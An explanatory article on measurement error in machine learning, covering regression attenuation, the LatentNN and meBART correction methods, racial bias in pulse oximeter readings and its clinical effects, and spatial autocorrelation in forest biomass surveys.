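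With Berkson error, the true values at a recorded x average x, so E(Y | x) = βx and a straight line keeps its slope. Differences between people in the same area only add scatter, which makes an effect harder to detect. But Berkson error can change a curve. If Y = Z², the average outcome at x is x² + Var(U), which is above the true curve by the variance of the error at every x.

Even classical error reliably flattens the learned relationship only when there is a single noisy input. With several, it can bias an estimated effect in any direction, according to the *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* in nutrition research. For example, if people who eat a lot of vegetables also exercise more, and a questionnaire measures exercise poorly, vegetables will appear to have some of the benefits of exercise.

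### A network with over 4,000 parameters

Ting (2026), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, tested whether a neural network can escape a problem that arises in straight-line regression. The test used the relationship Y = 2Z and 1,000 training cases, with true inputs spread evenly between −5 and 5. The network had two hidden layers of 64 units each and over 4,000 parameters.

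Ting plotted the network's predictions for 200 new cases against the true outcomes and measured the slope of that plot, because a network has no single slope to compare with β. A slope of 1 means no compression. The slope was about 0.9 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 3, 0.5 at a ratio of 1 and 0.1 at a ratio of 0.3. Ordinary linear regression gave the same results, and both methods followed the theoretical curve, as linear regression had in the first paper with 10,000 cases. On a cubic relationship at a ratio of 2, a larger network had a slope of about 0.65, compared with 0.80 for a linear relationship.

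The theory of flexible learners predicts this, because E(Y | x) is itself a straight line with the flattened slope when Z and U are normally distributed.

Ting also varied the strength of regularisation, but the slope did not change, because the compression is present even in a perfect fit. Bayesian neural networks do not remove the compression either. They average over many plausible sets of weights, but every set is learned from the same noisy inputs.

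Another common technique is to add fresh random noise to the spectra on each pass through the training data. The formula implies that this makes the flattening worse, although Ting writes that it leaves the attenuation factor unchanged. Adding noise as large as the original error doubles the error variance, so at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 the factor would fall from 0.50 to 0.33.

### LatentNN

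Statisticians have long had a remedy for straight lines, called Deming regression, which estimates each case's true input along with the slope. Ting's LatentNN extends the idea to neural networks:

1. Give every training input an additional adjustable number z, an estimate of its true value, and start it at the recorded value x.
2. Define a loss with two parts. The first is the squared gap between the outcome y and the network's output at z, divided by the variance of the outcome error. The second is the squared gap between x and z, divided by the variance of the input error.
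3. Adjust the network's weights and all the values of z together to minimise the total loss.
4. Penalise large weights in the network, so that it cannot fit the training data with an erratic function and convenient values of z.
5. To predict for a new star, feed its recorded spectrum into the trained network.

For example, suppose the network already has the correct slope of 2, both error variances are 1, and one case has x = 3 and y = 2. The estimate of the true input would be 1 from the outcome alone and 3 from the recorded input alone. The loss for this case is (2 − 2z)² + (3 − z)², which is lowest at z = 1.4. This is closer to 1 because, with a slope of 2, the outcome gives a more precise estimate of the true input than the recorded input does. Across many cases, such adjustments move the inputs back towards their true values and let the fitted line become steeper.

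In the one-dimensional test, LatentNN brought the slope of predictions against true outcomes back to about 1, even at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. Ting then applied it to simulated spectra of stars with metallicities between −2 and 0, all with the same temperature and surface gravity. The training set again had 1,000 stars, and the inputs were 3, 10 or 30 neighbouring pixels in a part of the infrared that is sensitive to metallicity.

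| Pixels and flux error | Slope, standard network | Slope, LatentNN | Standard network's prediction for a star at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels, 5% | 0.7 | about 0.95 or higher | −1.7 |
| 10 pixels, 10% | 0.5 | about 0.95 or higher | −1.5 |
| 3 pixels, 10% | 0.2 | 0.5 | −1.2 |

The last column assumes that the training stars centre on −1. A value of −1.5 could lead an astronomer to mistake a star from the Milky Way's old outer halo for a member of its thick disk.

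LatentNN did worst with three pixels, where its slope was 0.8 even at a flux error of 5 percent. With three pixels, each star has more unknown true values than with one, but too few pixels for their values to constrain one another. Ting recommends the method for signal-to-noise ratios of about 2 or more. Below that, the slope also varies more with the random starting point. Its standard deviation across eight runs was about 0.01 at a ratio of 10 and 0.09 at a ratio of 1.

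The user has to supply the sizes of both errors. The method corrects too little if the stated input error is too small, and can correct too much if that error is too large. Ting's simulations used the exact values, but an observer has to estimate them from a model of the instrument. The method also adds one parameter for each pixel of each star's spectrum, so 50,000 stars with 100 pixels each add 5 million parameters.

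### Whether the flattened fit is biased

The flattened fit often predicts no worse, even though it is biased. If the true input Z and the measurement error U are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and Y = 2Z and X = Z + U, then the attenuation factor is 0.5. A model trained to predict Y from X therefore learns a slope of 1, although the true relationship between Y and Z has a slope of 2.

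The error of this prediction is X − 2Z = U − Z, which has a mean square of 1 + 1 = 2. Using the true slope to predict 2X instead gives an error of 2U, which has a mean square of 4. If new inputs are measured without error, the two predictions become Z and 2Z.

| Prediction | Mean squared error, equally noisy inputs | Mean squared error, clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| X (flattened slope) | 2 | 1 |
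| 2X (true slope) | 4 | 0 |

When the new inputs are as noisy as the old ones, no function of X can predict Y better than the flattened fit. In *Nonparametric Prediction in Measurement Error Models*, Carroll, Delaigle and Hall explain that ordinary regression is also enough for general curves under this condition. If the noise differs, for instance because the new measurements come from another laboratory, the analyst has to know or estimate the distribution of the new errors.

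In the example, suppose the error in new inputs has variance v instead of 1. The flattened prediction then has a mean squared error of 1 + v, and using the true slope gives 4v, so the true slope is better when v is below one third. When v is one third, both give an error of 1.33, but a slope of 1.5 would give an error of 1.

Which of the two fits looks right also depends on whether cases are grouped by prediction or by true outcome. When the flattened model predicts 4, the true outcomes average 4, which is what a forecaster wants, but cases whose true outcome is 4 get predictions that average only 2. With the true slope, cases whose true outcome is 4 get predictions that average 4, but cases with a prediction of 4 have true outcomes that average only 2.

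Ting's measure, the slope of predictions against true outcomes, captures only the first direction. For the best possible forecast, this slope equals R², so it is below 1 whenever prediction is imperfect, even if the inputs are exact but a relevant variable is missing. Compressed predictions alone therefore do not show that measurement error is the cause. Ting's simulations can show this because they contain no other source of compression.

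The flattening causes serious errors when the stars of interest differ from the training population. Suppose astronomers know from its position that a group of stars belongs to the halo. The group's true inputs average −2, so its outcomes average −4. Predictions made with the flattened slope average −2, however many stars the group contains, while predictions made with the true slope average −4.

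Neither fit gives the right distribution of outcomes. The true outcomes in the example have a standard deviation of 2, while the flattened predictions have a standard deviation of 1.4. The corrected predictions have a standard deviation of 2.8 because multiplying X by 2 also doubles its noise. An astronomer counting stars with very low metallicity would still have to remove the effect of that noise.

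The choice between corrected and flattened predictions also affects later analyses that use them as an input. Corrected predictions equal the true outcome plus unrelated noise, which is classical error, so they would flatten the next regression. Flattened predictions have Berkson error, which would leave the slope of a straight line intact as long as the population stays the same.

### One dataset, several slopes

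An analyst who wants the true slope may be unable to find it from X and Y, even with unlimited data. Suppose all the variables are normal with mean 0, and Y now includes random noise. The two explanations below then imply the same joint distribution of X and Y, which is all the analyst can observe.

| | Slope of 2 | Slope of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true input | 1 | 2 |
| Variance of input error | 1 | 0 |
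| Variance of outcome noise | 1 | 3 |
| Variance of X | 2 | 2 |
| Covariance of X and Y | 2 | 2 |
| Variance of Y | 5 | 5 |

Means, variances and the covariance determine a joint normal distribution, so the two explanations produce identical data, as do others. For a slope b, the variance must be 2/b for the true input, 2 − 2/b for the input error and 5 − 2b for the outcome noise. Variances cannot be negative, so any slope from 1 to 2.5 fits the data, but a slope of zero does not.

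Reiersol (1950), in *Identifiability of a Linear Relation between Variables Which Are Subject to Error*, worked out the exact conditions under which such data determine the slope. Koopmans and Reiersol, in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (1950), used this problem to introduce a general account of identification. They allowed the two errors to be correlated, in which case normally distributed data are compatible with any slope. They called exact knowledge of the distribution of the observed variables "the limit of statistical inference", which larger samples can approach but not pass.

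This is why LatentNN needs the error sizes. If a user entered an input error of zero for the data above, a straight-line version would return a slope of 1, and nothing in the fit would reveal the mistake. Several kinds of additional information would settle the question:

- **Repeat measurements.** If two recordings of the same input have independent errors, their covariance equals the variance of the true input. It would be 1 if the slope is 2, and 2 if the slope is 1.
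- **A known error variance.** If a calibration study shows that the input error has variance 1, subtracting this from Var(X) leaves 1 for the true input. The slope is then 2/1 = 2.
- **An instrument.** This is a variable W that is related to the true input but not to either error, such as a reading from a different device. The slope is Cov(W, Y) / Cov(W, X), because the errors contribute to neither covariance.
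- **Non-normal data.** If the true input is skewed and the errors are independent of it and of each other, the average of XY² divided by the average of X²Y equals the slope, with all variables measured from their means.

The last option requires no extra measurements. Ben-Moshe (2014), in *Identification and Estimation of Errors-in-Variables Using Nonnormality of the Unobserved Regressors*, gives the condition for it to work with a single input and independent errors, which is that either the true input or both errors are non-normal. In simulations with two noisy inputs, 1,000 observations and true slopes of 1, the slopes from ordinary regression averaged between 0.75 and 0.82. Those from Ben-Moshe's method averaged between 1.00 and 1.02, but varied about three to four times as much across simulated datasets. A simpler method based on skewness failed when the true inputs had a symmetric distribution;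 its estimates averaged 0.83, with a standard error of 1.47. All such methods become less reliable as the true inputs approach normality, and they fail if the errors depend on the true values.

Ordinary training does not use this information even when the data contain it. The true inputs in Ting's one-dimensional experiment were evenly spread, and therefore not normally distributed, so the data determined the slope of 2. The standard network still learned the flattened relationship, which minimises its squared error.

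### Recovering a general curve

Measurement error is much harder to correct when the relationship could be any smooth curve than when it is a straight line, because the analyst has to undo the blurring of the whole curve instead of correcting one slope. Suppose the true inputs are evenly spread and the curve contains a ripple. If the ripple repeats every three standard deviations of a normally distributed error, averaging over the error leaves 11 percent of its height. If it repeats every two standard deviations, only 0.7 percent remains. Restoring this second ripple means magnifying it about 140 times, along with the sampling noise in the data.

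Fan and Truong (1993), in *Nonparametric Regression with Errors in Variables*, proved how quickly the best possible method can recover such a curve when the distribution of the measurement error is known. If that distribution is normal and the curve has two continuous derivatives, the estimation error shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n, where n is the sample size. Halving the estimation error then requires squaring the sample size, from 1,000 cases to a million, and halving it again requires a trillion. Without measurement error, each halving takes about six times as much data.

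The shape of the error distribution makes a large difference. Fan and Truong found much faster convergence rates for "ordinary smooth" errors, such as those from a double-exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. Double-exponential errors would leave 17 percent of the second ripple, compared with 0.7 percent for normal errors of the same variance.

These rates describe the hardest curves in a broad class, so they don't contradict Ting's results on straight lines, a cubic and smoothly varying spectra. But they do mean that an analyst who corrects for normally distributed error should not expect to recover fine detail by adding more stars. Repeat measurements help much more, because averaging them shrinks the error. In *Gaussian Processes with Errors in Variables*, Zhou, Pati and colleagues (2019) proved that one can recover the curve at nearly the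 usual rate if the error variance falls quickly enough as the sample grows, a condition they compare to having repeat measurements.

Forecasting can be far easier than recovering the true curve. Carroll and colleagues show that when future inputs are noisier than the training inputs, the estimation error can fall in proportion to 1/√n, so four times the data halves it. The target is then a curve even more blurred than the one in the training data, so the analyst has no fine detail to restore.

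### Tree models for noisy inputs

LatentNN returns a single best estimate for each true input. *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data* (McCoy, Wooten and Peterson, 2026) introduces meBART, which also measures how uncertain those estimates are. It extends Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and draws many plausible sets of trees instead of fitting one. meBART alternates between updating the trees given the current estimates of the true inputs and updating those estimates given the trees. The spread of the draws gives an interval around each prediction. Like LatentNN, meBART requires the size of the input error to be known.

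The researchers tested meBART on four one-dimensional functions, including a wave and a series of steps, with 100 training cases and a signal-to-noise ratio of 3. For all four, meBART had the lowest median error on clean test inputs, but it had no such advantage on noisy ones, where its results also varied more than BART's on two functions with a sudden jump. With five inputs, meBART and BART did about equally well on noisy test data, while meBART's advantage on clean data grew with the size of the measurement error. These conditions favoured meBART because the simulated inputs were normally distributed, as it assumes.

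McCoy and colleagues use a function that jumps from −1 to 1 at zero to explain why meBART predicts less accurately than BART from noisy inputs. Suppose a case has a recorded input of −0.2 but a true input above zero, so its outcome is 1. meBART predicts about −1, which would be correct if the true input were −0.2, and its squared error is about 4. BART has learned a blurred version of the jump and predicts about 0, so its squared error is about 1.

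They also applied both methods to medical data. For 375 stem cell transplant patients, they used the diversity of gut bacteria to predict how many days the new cells took to start producing blood. The mean squared error was 19.5 for meBART and 19.1 for BART. For 809 other people, they used self-reported exercise to predict body mass index, and the error was 60.0 for meBART and 61.0 for BART. Both differences are well within the standard errors of about 3. meBART produced smoother curves in both cases, but the held-out inputs were as noisy as the training inputs, so these scores cannot show which curve is closer to the true relationship. Finding out would require more accurate measurements for some of the same people, such as exercise data from motion sensors and heart-rate monitors.

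## Pulse oximeters: an input whose error differs between groups of patients

Correcting for noise in stellar spectra requires knowing how large the noise is. Hospitals rely on pulse oximeters, whose errors vary with the patient in both average and spread, and hospital records seldom contain the data needed to estimate either.

### How a pulse oximeter works

Oxygen saturation is the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that carries oxygen. The most accurate way to measure it is to analyse blood taken from an artery, often in the wrist. Doctors call the result SaO2. The procedure is uncomfortable, as Harvard Medical School explains, and staff cannot repeat it as often as they can read a pulse oximeter, which usually clips onto the finger and gives a continuous estimate called SpO2. Here, SaO2 is the true value Z and SpO2 is the recorded value X.

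A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin absorbs the two kinds of light in different proportions depending on whether it carries oxygen. The device converts the light that gets through into an oxygen saturation, using a formula that the manufacturer fitted to measurements on volunteers. Melanin, the main pigment in skin, absorbs light too, especially red light, so a formula fitted mostly to people with light skin can be wrong for people with dark skin. Melanin also leaves less light for the sensor, so noise makes up a larger share of the signal and the readings scatter more (Patwari, Huang and Bonetta-Misteli, 2022, *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction*).

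### How often low oxygen goes unnoticed

Readings that are too high are the dangerous ones, because they can hide low oxygen. Researchers call this hidden or occult hypoxemia. Their definitions usually require an SaO2 below 88 percent, but differ on how high the oximeter reading has to be.

*Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (Wong, Charpignon and colleagues, 2021) combined five American hospital databases. It matched the first arterial sample from each of 87,971 hospital stays, by 79,044 patients, with the closest oximeter reading from the five minutes before. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (Fawzy, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studied 24,504 people in hospital with COVID-19, many of whom had several samples. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and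 surgical inpatients* (Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues, 2022) used 30,039 pairs of measurements from general wards in American veterans' hospitals.

| Study | Oximeter reading while SaO2 was below 88% | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, first sample of each stay | 88% or higher | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| Fawzy and colleagues, patients with at least one episode | 92–96% | 18.3% | 13.0% |
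| Fawzy and colleagues, pairs of measurements | 92–96% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Valbuena and colleagues, pairs with a reading of 92% or higher | 92% or higher | 19.6% | 15.6% |

The percentages are not comparable between rows. The COVID-19 patients had about nine pairs of measurements each, so each had several chances to have an episode. In the veterans' hospitals, doctors drew arterial blood on fewer than two in every thousand days of oximeter monitoring, presumably when they were already worried about the patient. The rate among all ward patients is therefore probably much lower than 15 to 20 percent.

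Within each row, hidden low oxygen was between 1.3 and 1.4 times as common among Black patients. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (Parr, Beech and colleagues, 2024) pooled the studies published up to January 2024 and estimated the ratio at 1.67 (95 percent interval 1.47 to 1.90). All of these figures describe only patients who had an arterial sample, so nobody knows how often the oximeter was wrong for the others. In the data that Wong and colleagues used, White patients had an arterial sample in 5.6 percent of hospital visits and Black patients in 2.8 percent.

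### One reading with two meanings

Wong and colleagues also worked out the risk of hidden low oxygen at different oximeter readings.

| Oximeter reading | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| 88–92% | 26.1% | 22.8% |
| 93–96% | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| 97–100% | 4.3% | 2.7% |

Suppose a developer trains a model on the Black and White patients in this study to predict low oxygen from the reading alone. A quarter of the patients with readings from 93 to 96 were Black, so with unlimited data the model would estimate a 7.6 percent risk for everyone in that range. This is too high for the White patients and much too low for the Black patients. More patients from the same hospitals would only make the estimate more precise. If the model were trained at a hospital with the same devices where a tenth of such patients were Black, it would estimate a risk of 6.9 percent.

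Random error of the same size for everyone flattens the learned relationship, as with the stellar spectra, but a given reading still implies the same risk in each group if the groups have the same distribution of true values. The groups in the table may differ in their true values as well as in their device errors. If low oxygen were more common among the Black patients who had blood drawn, their risk at a given reading would be higher even with identical device errors, so the table does not isolate the device's contribution. The COVID-19 study compared the errors directly and found that, after adjustment for age, illness and other variables, the oximeter overestimated saturation by 0.93 percentage points more for Black patients than for White patients.

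Measurement error is differential when it is related to the outcome even among people with the same true value. An oximeter's error can become differential when a model omits skin pigmentation. If patients with darker skin also have worse outcomes for other reasons, such as slower treatment, high readings and bad outcomes go together among patients with equal SaO2. The usual corrections for random error assume that the error is not differential.

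Adding race to the model helps only partly, because people whom hospitals record as Black have a wide range of skin colours. Patwari and colleagues point out that American law and custom long classed anyone with any known Black ancestry as Black. Hospital databases rarely record skin colour, but ZME Science describes a study that measured it with both a colour chart and a spectrophotometer, an instrument that measures the light that skin reflects. The oximeters read too low on average, but often read too high for patients with darker skin.

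### Why a correction by race falls short

Subtracting a fixed amount from Black patients' oximeter readings could equalise the average error between Black and White patients, but it would not reduce the spread of the errors. Patwari and colleagues tested this correction on 218,000 pairs of measurements from American intensive care units. Oximeters overestimated oxygen saturation by an average of 2.60 points for Black patients and 1.58 for White patients. The errors also varied more for Black patients. The oximeter read more than 10 points too high in 8.1 percent of their pairs, compared with 4.9 percent for White patients.

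The spread of the errors matters even after the average error has been corrected. Suppose that, at some reading, the true saturation is normally distributed around 90.5 in two groups of patients, with a standard deviation of 2 in the first and 3 in the second. In the first group, a saturation of 88 is 1.25 standard deviations below the mean, and about 11 percent of patients are below it. In the second, it is only 0.83 standard deviations below the mean, and about 20 percent of patients are below it. To limit the risk to 11 percent in the second group, a doctor would have to act whenever the corrected estimate fell below 91.75 instead of 90.5, and would then treat or test more people whose oxygen was fine.

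The same trade-off appeared in the hospital data. Patwari and colleagues treated the oximeter as an alarm that goes off below a chosen reading. They counted how many cases of low oxygen (SaO2 below 88 percent) it detected and how often it went off for patients without low oxygen.

| Patients and alarm threshold | Cases detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| White, below 88.5 | 30% | 2.5% |
| Black, below 88.5 | 22% | 2.8% |
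| Black, below 90.5 | 29.4% | 4.0% |

Raising the threshold by two points for Black patients nearly equalised detection rates but widened the gap in false-alarm rates. No pair of thresholds equalised both rates. For Asian patients, a shift of about one point brought both rates close to those for White patients, although this result came from one-twentieth as much data.

This is a good argument against expecting equal performance from a correction, but it does not show that a correction would be useless. If a false alarm only means another blood test, a hospital might accept a false-alarm rate of 4.0 percent to find 29 percent of cases instead of 22. Detection rates also depend on how far the patients' oxygen has fallen, because a saturation of 87 is easier to miss than one of 75. The size of that fall can differ between groups for reasons unrelated to the device.

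The difference in spread is also less certain than the difference in averages. In the recent hospital studies that Parr and colleagues pooled, the standard deviation of the error was 4.48 points for Black patients and 3.80 for White patients, with widely overlapping intervals. In older studies, the figures were 1.68 and 1.55. Some of the spread in hospital data comes from sources other than the device, because a patient's oxygen can change in the minutes between the two measurements and staff sometimes label blood from a vein as arterial. However, the racial gap in hidden low oxygen remained when Valbuena and colleagues kept only pairs of measurements taken within two minutes of each other.

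Part of the wider spread may come from using race in place of skin colour. Suppose half the patients in a group have an average error of 0 and the other half, who have darker skin, have an average error of 4 points, with a standard deviation of 2 in each half. The whole group then has an average error of 2 and a variance of 2² + 2² = 8, so its standard deviation is 2.8. Subtracting 2 from every reading makes the readings in the first half 2 points too low on average and those in the second half 2 points too high. A measurement of skin colour would let the hospital subtract the right amount from each half and bring the standard deviation back to 2. It would not remove the remaining scatter, which includes noise from a weak light signal.

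One arterial sample shows how wrong the oximeter is for an individual patient, but using it to correct later readings works only if the error stays about the same. Valbuena and colleagues examined about 3,000 days on which a patient had two pairs of oximeter and arterial measurements. Among White patients whose first pair agreed closely, 2.7 percent had hidden low oxygen at a later oximeter reading of 92. The estimate for Black patients was 12.9 percent, but its interval runs from below zero to 29 percent, so the result only weakly suggests that their errors change more during a day.

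Karli and Unluturk trained machine-learning models to predict SaO2 from SpO2 and personal characteristics, including race, and the predictions were more accurate than the raw readings. *Development and validation of a bedside-available machine learning model to predict discrepancies* describes a model that predicts when an oximeter will read too high. Low blood pressure, low body temperature and rapid breathing were associated with larger discrepancies. The model had an AUC of 0.73 on the data used to develop it but only 0.56 on records from a different source, which is little better than chance. After the researchers updated the model with some of the new records, its AUC rose to 0.70 on later ones. Each hospital may therefore have to refit such models using arterial samples from its own patients.

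### Clinical models that use SpO2

Some models use SpO2 to estimate another measurement. *Machine learning based algorithms to impute PaO2 from SpO2 values* (Ren, Zupetic and colleagues, 2022) describes models that estimate PaO2, the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood, which doctors use to grade lung failure. The data were 20,198 records of patients on ventilators. The inputs were SpO2 and two ventilator settings: the proportion of oxygen in the air and the pressure kept in the lungs between breaths. Adding four more inputs, including blood pressure and temperature, had barely improved the estimates. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in millimetres of mercury.

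| Method | All patients | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 84.7 | 88.7 | 84.6 |
| Linear regression | 88.8 | 91.1 | 88.3 |
| Published non-linear equation | 91.8 | 95.8 | 91.8 |
| Published log-linear equation | 117.7 | 117.4 | 117.7 |

The neural network was the most accurate method in both groups, but its error was still very large and only slightly smaller than linear regression's. The error is large mainly because saturation cannot rise above 100 percent while arterial oxygen pressure can keep rising, rather than because of skin colour. Three of the paper's example patients had oximeter readings of 100 but arterial oxygen pressures of 190, 217 and 304. More than four-fifths of the records had readings of 97 or higher, where SpO2 contains little information about pressure.

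Among patients with readings below 97, the network's root mean square error was 72.1 for Black patients and 67.8 for White patients. Ren and colleagues included this comparison because of concern about hidden low oxygen, and they emphasise that the network outperformed the published equations in both groups. But the comparison doesn't answer that concern, because root mean square error treats overestimates and underestimates alike and so cannot show whether the network makes Black patients' lungs look healthier than they are.

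Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning*, measured how much performance models lose by using SpO2 instead of SaO2. Their data contained 163,396 pairs of SpO2 and SaO2 measurements from 34,252 intensive care patients. They trained two sets of models on the same patients, with the same settings and other inputs, but gave one set SpO2 and the other SaO2. One task was to predict whether the patient would die in hospital.

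Among patients whose oximeter read at least 3 points too high, boosted trees with SaO2 identified 63 percent of the deaths, and boosted trees with SpO2 identified 59 percent. The falsely high SpO2 readings made these patients appear healthier, which lowered their predicted risks. But the SpO2 model had higher overall accuracy in this group, because it raised fewer false alarms among the patients who survived. The lower SaO2 values raise predicted risks for everyone in the group, so some of the difference in detected deaths is equivalent to lowering the threshold for predicting death. The AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, barely differed between the two models. For Black patients as a group, the differences between the models were not statistically significant.

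The small loss is partly due to the models' other inputs, which included blood tests, vital signs and recent organ failure scores. The respiratory part of such a score normally comes from arterial oxygen pressure, so the model with SpO2 still had some information from arterial blood. A model for patients at home, who have an oximeter but no blood tests, could lose much more.

The oximeter's error can also affect the outcome that a model learns to predict. Sleep clinics often count a pause in breathing only if a large enough fall in the oximeter reading follows it. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that such scoring identified about 20 percent fewer of the breathing events visible in airflow recordings for Black participants than for White participants. A model trained on the resulting severity scores would learn the undercount, and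 a test against the same scores would not reveal it.

### Effects on treatment

During the pandemic, the hospitals in the COVID-19 study gave certain drugs to patients whose saturation was below 94 percent. Fawzy and colleagues studied patients whose first arterial sample was below this limit. If the oximeter also read below 94, the median time to treatment was 6.5 hours. If it read 94 or higher, the median was 7.3 hours and the odds of returning to hospital within 30 days were 2.4 times as high, though deaths were not more common. Black patients had 46 percent higher odds than White patients of such a falsely high first reading. Among patients with a falsely high reading, the delay did not differ detectably by race.

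Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, reached a different conclusion about invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube. Race can be related to ventilation in many ways, for instance through differences in illness. The researchers wanted to isolate the part that runs through oxygen measurements, which they defined as

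expected outcome for Black patients − expected outcome if their oxygen measurements followed the pattern of White patients with the same other test results

They estimated this difference with a doubly robust method and boosted trees, like those in the Windows study, on two intensive care databases.

| | eICU (37,222 admissions) | MIMIC-IV (4,897 admissions) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the share of patients ventilated | −0.21 percentage points | −0.46 percentage points |
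| Effect on the duration of ventilation | +2.3 hours | +7.4 hours |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that oximeter discrepancies have a minimal effect on who receives ventilation and a larger effect on how long it lasts. They suggest that doctors use other information to compensate for misleading readings when deciding whether to ventilate. This is plausible, and it would explain the contrast with the COVID-19 drugs, for which a saturation limit determined eligibility.

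The estimates depend on the strong assumptions that age, sex and earlier illness account for all the confounding at admission, and that oxygen measurements and other test results have no unrecorded common cause. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is not identified if such a cause exists. The second assumption is doubtful in intensive care, where a worsening infection can both lower a patient's oxygen and change other test results. The oxygen measurements in the model also include SaO2 itself, so the estimated effect includes real differences in oxygen as well as device error.

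The choice of patients matters even more, because the study included only stays of at least 24 hours with at least one arterial sample. Doctors could see these patients' true saturation, so a wrong oximeter reading could do less harm to them than to patients who had no sample. The result therefore cannot rule out an effect on ventilation among patients without one.

The reported precision is also hard to believe. The 95 percent interval for the MIMIC-IV rate extends only 0.1 percentage points either side of the estimate. If about 40 percent of patients in a sample of that size were ventilated, the margin of error for that share alone would be more than 1 point. The intervals may reflect the uncertainty in the average of the study's 500 resamples instead of the spread among them. If so, the correct intervals would be about 22 times as wide, and all four effects would be compatible with zero.

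### Regulators and newer devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges oximeters by their root mean square error against arterial blood, which combines the average error and the spread:

root mean square error = √(average error² + standard deviation²)

For approval, this must be no more than about 2 to 3 points. In the veterans' hospitals, the same formula gives 7.0 points for White patients and 8.3 for Black patients, although some of the error comes from timing and labelling problems in hospital records. Since 2013, the FDA has asked manufacturers to include at least two people with dark skin in their tests, or 15 percent of the participants if that is more. Two people are too few to estimate either the average error or its spread for a group.

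In January 2025, the FDA proposed stricter tests in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft labelled as not for implementation. The draft asks for more participants and, Healio (2025) reports, two assessments of skin tone, one by eye against the Monk Skin Tone Scale and one calculated from an instrument's colour measurement. RAPS, an organisation for regulatory professionals, adds that manufacturers should collect data from real-world use as well as laboratory tests. A device that performs comparably across skin tones could carry a statement on its label. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA also recommended that manufacturers re-evaluate devices already on the market.

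Pennic (2026) reports in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* that Philips received FDA clearance in July 2026 for a new finger sensor with a root mean square error of 1.6 points across a range of skin tones. Medtronic has received clearance for a new signal processor that it designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones, according to 3BL Media's *Medtronic receives FDA clearance for Nellcor™ pulse*. An overall error figure can still hide a difference between groups. A device with an error of 1.4 points for 85 percent of participants and 2.45 points for the other 15 percent would also have an overall error of 1.6 points.

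Better oximeters will not correct the readings already in hospital records. The databases in the five-database study do not include the brand of oximeter, so a developer cannot tell which device produced a reading. A model trained on them has learned what a reading of 94 meant on the older oximeters, and its predictions could be wrong for patients who wear a more accurate one.

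## Forest biomass in central Africa: neighbouring plots are not independent evidence

A forest stores much of its carbon in its aboveground biomass, the mass of its trees above the soil. Field crews can measure trees only in scattered plots, so researchers train models on those plots to predict biomass everywhere else from satellite images and climate records. Plots close together usually contain similar forest, so researchers need to check separately whether a map's reported accuracy is right and whether the model has learned how biomass depends on its inputs.

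### How much a cluster of plots is worth

*Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling* (Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev, 2025) defines spatial autocorrelation as the tendency of nearby observations to be more alike than distant ones. Neighbouring forest plots share soil, rainfall and often a logging history, so a second plot 500 metres from the first adds less information than one in another province.

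In the simplest case, a survey has n plots in equal clusters of m. Biomass has variance σ² in every plot, two plots in the same cluster have a correlation of ρ, and plots in different clusters are independent. Each plot then has a covariance of ρσ² with each of the m − 1 others in its cluster. Adding up all the variances and covariances gives

variance of the survey's mean = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

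For independent plots, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. The effective sample size is therefore

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 plots in 20 clusters of 50 and a correlation of 0.5 between plots in the same cluster, the effective sample size is 1,000/25.5, or about 39. If the standard deviation of biomass is 80 tonnes per hectare, the standard error of the mean is 12.8 tonnes per hectare. An analyst who treated the plots as independent would report 2.5 tonnes per hectare.

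| Survey, with ρ = 0.5 | Plots | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 20 clusters of 50 | 1,000 | 39 |
| 20 clusters of 500 | 10,000 | 40 |
| 200 clusters of 50 | 10,000 | 392 |

The amount of information grows in proportion to the number of places sampled, and even ten times as many plots in the same places would add almost no information. The same applies to any data that come in groups, including preference labels when each annotator supplies many.

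In a real forest, correlation fades gradually with distance instead of stopping at the edge of a cluster. The effective sample size also depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. If the analyst compares valley floors with ridges within the same clusters, whatever the plots in a cluster share cancels out, and clustering can make the estimate more precise.

### Unrelated variables that appear related

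Autocorrelation can also produce an association between unrelated variables. Suppose biomass and bedrock magnetism are unrelated, but both change gradually across a country. In the extreme case, where each is constant within a cluster, the 1,000 plots contain only 20 separate pairs of values, and 20 random pairs are quite often correlated by chance.

In a standard test that treats the 1,000 plots as independent, any correlation beyond ±0.06 is significant. If both variables are constant within each of 20 clusters, there are only 20 independent pairs of values, and the correct threshold is ±0.44. Two unrelated variables will therefore appear significantly correlated in the standard test about 80 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. If each variable has a within-cluster correlation of 0.5, the rate is still roughly 60 percent.

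Adding plots to the same clusters makes this worse. With 500 plots per cluster, the standard threshold falls to ±0.02, and about 93 percent of unrelated pairs pass when both variables are constant within clusters.

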